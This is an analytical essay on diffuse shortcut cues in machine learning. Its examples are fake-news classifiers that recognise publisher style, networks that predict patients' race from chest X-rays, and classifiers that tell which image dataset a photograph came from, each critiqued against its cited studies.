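A cue can be diffuse because many weak signs add up. Suppose an image has 729 small areas whose brightness varies independently, and the two classes differ in average brightness by 0.1 standard deviations in each area. By the formula from the retina example, a single area gives an AUC of 0.53. All 729 together are equivalent to one feature that differs by 0.1 × √729 = 2.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.97. Removing a ninth of the areas only reduces the AUC to 0.96, but it falls to 0.74 if just a ninth are left.

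A cue can also be diffuse because the same sign repeats across the whole input, like a tint over a photograph. Removing a ninth of the image again barely affects accuracy, but the model now does as well on any single ninth as on the whole image. Testing the model on one part alone can therefore distinguish the two kinds of diffuse cue, which removing one part can't do.

### A fake-news corpus

The ISOT corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained to separate the two routinely score above 0.98. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Yuvraj Verma examines what these classifiers learn. The label depends entirely on who published an article, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the publisher.

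The scores are *F1* values. Precision is the share of the articles called fake that really have that label, and recall is the share of the fake articles that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1. After Verma cleaned the corpus, 46.1% of the articles were fake, so calling everything fake would score about 0.63.

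The corpus records a subject for each article. Real articles have only the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake ones have six others. A classifier given only this field scored 1.000, so this attribute baseline leaves no accuracy unexplained. But a classifier given only the text must rely on the words, and the baseline doesn't show which ones.

Verma's main text classifier is simple. It gives a weight to each word and pair of words and adds up the weights of those that occur in an article. It scored 0.9935 on titles and bodies. Part of that came from two obvious flaws in the corpus. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. With both flaws removed, the classifier still scored 0.9814. (The paper's abstract counts the subject field as a third flaw removed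 at this step, but the classifier that scored 0.9935 had not seen that field either.)

To find out whether a few words carried the rest, Verma deleted those with the largest weights.

| Strongest words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

The decline is slow, as one would expect of a diffuse cue, but it is larger than it looks. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly quadruples, from 0.019 to 0.074, so the thousand words did matter. Deleting words changes the classifier's vocabulary, so Verma presumably retrained it each time. If so, the table shows how well a new classifier can do without those words, which may be better than the original would do.

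Other tests also showed that the signal was in many places. The model scored 0.9265 using titles alone and 0.9772 using bodies alone. A vocabulary of 5,000 words and word pairs worked slightly better than one of 175,406. Training on only 543 articles still gave a score of 0.9334.

### A register

Verma writes that the shortcut is a register, the kind of language people use in a particular setting, rather than a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The words that most strongly indicated a real article included "said", the days of the week and "factbox", all typical of a news agency. Those that indicated a fake one included "video", "watch" and the credits "featured image" and "getty images", which are typical of web publishing.

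The name fits these words, but the twenty strongest words also include "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "republican", which reflect subject matter as much as style. The classifier seems to use everything that differs between Reuters and the other outlets, including their choice of topics. A direct test of the register would be to rewrite false stories in the style of a news agency and true ones in the style of the flagged outlets. The audit didn't include this test, but it cites earlier work by Schuster and colleagues in which detectors based on style did much worse once style no longer indicated whether a text was true.

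Training on older articles and testing on newer ones, a common way to make a test more realistic, didn't expose this cue. A linear classifier's AUC was 0.9995 on a random split and 0.9993 on the split by date. Verma's explanation is that the publishers' house styles hardly changed over 2016 and 2017, so the cue worked just as well on the later articles.

A split by subject was harder. Verma trained on articles about US politics and three of the fake subjects, and tested on world news and the other three. The classifier's *average precision*, which averages precision over cut-offs from the strictest to the most lenient, was 0.9475, compared with 0.9995 on the random split. Precision tends to fall as fake articles become rarer, and they made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of this one. Verma wrongly calls the measure immune to such changes and treats the difference as a real loss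 of 5.2 points. The split by date offers a fairer comparison, since 11% of its test articles were fake. Average precision there was 0.9964, so most of the loss seems to come from the change of subject.

Even in the split by subject, all the real articles come from Reuters. A classifier can therefore still use the agency's style, which may be why the AUC remained as high as 0.987.

Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the same articles. It did better than the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but worse on the split by subject. Its average precision on that split had a mean of 0.861 over five runs and was below the linear classifier's in every run. It labelled nearly every article fake, which gave it a mean F1 of 0.26. Its score on held-out articles about the training subjects was 0.9999, so the usual checks would not have revealed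 the problem. Results from one small model with default settings are weak evidence about larger models, but they show that a better score on this corpus doesn't have to mean a better detector.

### From articles to single claims

Verma then tested the classifiers on LIAR, a set of 1,267 political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated individually. Two linear classifiers had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and DistilBERT had an AUC of 0.57. None of them was as accurate as a rule that called every statement true.

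This would happen if the classifiers had learned only to recognise publishers, but it could also happen because the datasets differ in length and type of text. LIAR's statements are single claims averaging 18 words, while ISOT's articles are news reports averaging 415. A classifier that could judge whole articles fairly well might still fail on one sentence, and a cue spread through the language has less room to appear in 18 words. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the source and the type of text together.

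Verma confirmed that every LIAR statement contains at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, but one familiar word in 18 gives a classifier little information. The score for ISOT titles is more helpful because it shows that a short text can be enough to separate the publishers, although that classifier was trained on titles.

So the transfer test is good evidence that a high score on ISOT doesn't carry over to checking claims, but weaker evidence that the classifiers learned nothing about the accuracy of articles. Testing the classifiers on true and false articles from the same publishers would be more decisive, and Verma suggests using an outlet's retracted or corrected articles.

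### Race from medical images

The cue in the fake-news corpus can be traced to the publishers, but researchers have found a diffuse signal in medical images that they can't explain as well. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to do from such images. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 for patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 for patients from another one. It was also well above chance for chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

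Predictors that used recorded attributes did much worse than the networks. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65, and two methods that can learn combinations of attributes did no better, at 0.64. The networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. Among patients with no abnormal findings, they scored 0.91 to 0.95, about the same as among all patients.

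A network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other comparisons. A smaller training set could be responsible, since balancing a dataset often means discarding images. But the paper's main text doesn't discuss this result, and disease may contribute more than the other comparisons suggest.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to destroy the signal:

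- Filters. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on images with most of the fine detail gone still did well, and so did networks trained on images with only fine detail, including some that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. With the low-pass filter, the AUC fell sharply only when little more than a blur was left.
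- Resolution. The AUC was above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels. It fell below that size, but remained better than chance even at 4 by 4, which is 16 pixels.
- Noise and blur. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- Bone. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 on one collection and 0.945 on another.
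- Regions. Networks did better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the whole image. Covering the parts that heatmaps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.
- Patches. They divided the X-rays into a grid of nine patches. Removing any one patch made little difference, and in most cases a single patch was almost as good as the whole image.
- Equipment. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still predicted race well.

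No edit removed the signal completely while leaving the image usable for diagnosis. The paper's conclusion that noise and any reasonable loss of resolution fail to remove the signal is a little too strong, since a fall from 0.97 to 0.64 means most of the signal was gone.

The patch test is the most informative. Most patches were nearly sufficient alone and none was necessary, so they must carry much of the same information. If the networks had added up independent weak signs from all over the image, a single patch, which covers a ninth of it, should have given an AUC of around 0.74, as in the invented example. The shared information could come from something that affects the whole image, such as the exposure or the software that adjusts the contrast, or from a property of tissue that is present throughout the chest.

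The equipment test rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the network recognises a hospital or scanner and infers race from the mix of patients imaged there. It doesn't rule out differences in how patients are imaged on the same machine. Gichoya and colleagues note that everyone in two of their collections was imaged in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race", but staff can still choose different settings and positions for different patients.

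### Attempts to name the signal

Something that affects the whole X-ray may leave a trace in how light or dark the pixels are. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested this on 298,827 frontal X-rays. They counted how many pixels in each image had each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. A small neural network given only these counts predicted self-reported race with an AUC of 0.69, and an ensemble of decision trees had an AUC of 0.77.

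The retina formula can turn these results into differences in standard deviations, which are easier to compare. It assumes that each predictor's scores follow bell curves of equal spread in the two groups. The figures come from different collections, so they are only a rough guide.

| What the predictor uses | AUC | Equivalent difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.18 |
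| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Counts of each shade of grey | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| The whole chest X-ray | 0.97 | 2.66 |

The shades of grey explain more of the signal than the recorded attributes do, but they leave most of it unexplained. If everything else in the image were independent of them, it would have to separate the classes by 2.44 standard deviations, because the squares of independent separations add up. That separation alone would be enough for an AUC of 0.96.

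The counts also don't identify a cause, because body size, exposure and contrast settings can all change how many pixels are dark. Burns and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups defined by such factors, including scanner model, exposure and body-mass index, to see how much these factors affected the predictions.

How staff take the X-ray is another candidate. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) credit a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper by Lotter with showing that technical settings help a great deal in detecting race, especially the view (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient). Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed from the front and others standing up from the back. The view changes the whole image, and it is a cue to race if the share of bedside X-rays differs between racial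 groups.

Sutariya and Petersen don't say how much the view contributes. By the formula for how well a diagnosis alone can reveal the clinic, the view alone would give an AUC of 0.97 only if the share of X-rays taken from the front differed between the groups by 94 percentage points. Nearly all of one group's X-rays would have to be taken from the front, and nearly all of the other's from the back. The view can therefore be an important part of the explanation, but other cues must contribute too.

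Lotter's result also shows that the attribute baseline of 0.65 was incomplete. The baseline included facts about the patient but not the camera settings or view, which X-ray files often record. Including them would have made the baseline stronger and probably left less unexplained.

### Predicting race and using it

If a network can learn to predict race from an image, the image contains information about race, but a network trained to detect disease may not use that information. Khara and colleagues' breast-density networks, for instance, encoded race even when trained on women of only one racial group.

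Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they found no new differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups. Yet they write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes. They infer this from their results and earlier reports of such differences, and none of their experiments tests it.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, is one of those reports. Underdiagnosis means wrongly calling a sick patient healthy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the study found that standard models did this more often for Black patients, but Glocker and colleagues later found that such gaps tended to disappear after they controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Groups that differ in those respects would have different error rates even if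 a model made no use of race.

MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that were best at predicting demographic attributes also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suspect the models use demographic shortcuts, but as with the similar finding about probes, the training data may have caused both the predictive ability and the gaps.

A more direct test would change the cue to race in an X-ray and leave the signs of disease alone. Nobody knows how to make that edit, because the cue seems to be everywhere in the image, including the parts that show the disease. Sutariya and Petersen tried a cruder approach. They trained networks to detect disease in frontal chest X-rays after one of three kinds of preprocessing. Masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cut the image to a rectangle around the lungs,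 and CLAHE evened out the contrast in small tiles of the image. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race.

All training used one collection, MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs, for other patients in that collection and for patients in a second collection, CheXpert.

| Preprocessing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
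|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On MIMIC-CXR, none of the methods made much difference to race. The networks encoded about as much about it when they saw little besides the lungs. CLAHE also left the figure unchanged, although it alters the shades of grey that Burns and colleagues found informative. The original shades are therefore probably not necessary for what these networks encode, even though they are enough to predict race fairly well. (CLAHE has a limit on how far it can change the contrast, so it may have left some of the original differences in place.)

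Sutariya and Petersen emphasise the results on CheXpert, where cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected disease detection. They conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the final layer that predicted race was trained only on MIMIC-CXR. The lower score on CheXpert may mean that this layer transfers less well to new images, and a layer trained on CheXpert might still predict race well. Masking lowered the scores for both race and disease on CheXpert, which looks like a general problem with transfer.

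The differences in diagnostic AUC between racial groups are more direct evidence of whether the networks used a shortcut. Cropping reduced the average difference from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but increased it from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. These small changes in opposite directions give little reason to think that cropping removed a shortcut, or that the networks had been using one.

### Which dataset did a photograph come from?

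Computer vision has a similar puzzle. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell which of three large internet collections, YFCC, CC or DataComp, a photograph came from, using a million photographs from each. It was right on 84.7% of new photographs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

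As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from one collection. A network could memorise which training photograph belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new photographs. So the 84.7% accuracy comes from real differences between the collections. Networks retrained on blurred photographs still reached 78% to 81%, and those retrained on noisy ones reached 75% to 77%. Liu and He took this as evidence that technical traces such as JPEG compression were not the main cause, but they wrote that the form of the bias remained "largely unclear".

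Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the cue by transforming the photographs and training a new network on each version. The last column of the table shows how far each network's accuracy exceeded guessing, as a share of the margin achieved with the original photographs.

| What the network sees | Accuracy | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
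| Original photographs | 82.0% | 100% |
| Only fine detail | 79.2% | 94% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | 82% |
| Only gradual changes in brightness | 70.4% | 76% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% | 63% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% | 39% |
| One average colour | 48.5% | 31% |

The six shares below the first row add up to 385%. The versions overlap, so we can't divide the network's accuracy among them. The same caution applies to the race predictors. An AUC of 0.77 from shades of grey shows how well that information predicts race on its own, but not what share of a full network's accuracy comes from it.

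Zeng and colleagues emphasise content and shape, describing YFCC as rich in outdoor scenes and people, and DataComp as rich in digital graphics. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the networks mostly rely on slight traces left by resizing photographs of different original sizes to a common size. They report that networks could use such traces to distinguish the sources even in computer-generated images with no meaningful content. They also point to a tiny network in Liu and He's study that reached 72.4% with only 7,000 parameters. So small a network probably did not recognise the content of the scenes better than the researchers did.

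Their experiment shows that a network can learn from traces of resizing alone, but not that Liu and He's network relied on them. The captions are evidence that content matters too, because a sentence about a photograph can't contain traces of resizing.

Saleknia and Sabokrou tried to measure content alone by grouping photographs according to features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The groups matched the collections barely better than chance. But this method groups photographs by whatever varies most. If all three collections contain people, products and landscapes in different proportions, the groups will probably follow those subjects and match the collections poorly, even though the collections differ in content. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart could still use the difference in proportions.

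### What would count as an explanation

Investigators can detect a diffuse cue without learning what it is, where it came from or how to remove it. A sticker beside a skin lesion is simpler, because once they find it, they can name it, ask who put it there and remove the cue by removing the sticker.

A name for a cue is useful if it leads to a new prediction. Calling the cue "register" implies that a false story in the style of Reuters would pass as real, which someone could test. "Shades of grey" is less useful because it describes a predictor's input without explaining why the shades differ between racial groups. A name can be useful without covering every part of the cue, but it explains nothing if it only restates that the model succeeds.

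How the data was collected can explain a cue that has no good name. In the fake-news corpus, true and false articles came from different publishers, which accounts for the word "Reuters", the photo credits, the choice of subjects and other differences that nobody has listed. Collecting both true and false articles from each publisher can fix the problem without anyone having to identify each difference, because the publisher then no longer indicates the label.

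But knowing where a cue came from doesn't always show which cue a model uses. Researchers know how the three photograph collections were made, but still disagree about whether networks recognise their content or the traces of resizing, both of which result from the same choices about what to collect. For race in chest X-rays, the source is only partly known. The view and other settings contribute, but networks can identify race from images of different body parts and from different hospitals, so a quirk of one clinic is an unlikely explanation.

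Researchers can list the edits that destroy a signal without knowing what the signal is or where it comes from. Shuffling a photograph's pixels removes most of a network's ability to identify which collection it came from, so most of the signal must lie in how neighbouring pixels fit together. Reducing a chest X-ray to a few pixels removes most of the information about race, but presumably most signs of disease as well, so this edit helps to describe the cue but doesn't offer a way to get rid of it. A useful edit for a diagnostic model must remove much more of the cue than of the signs of disease. Researchers have to check this on each collection with a newly trained race predictor, because the old one may fail only because the edited images are unfamiliar, even if the cue remains.
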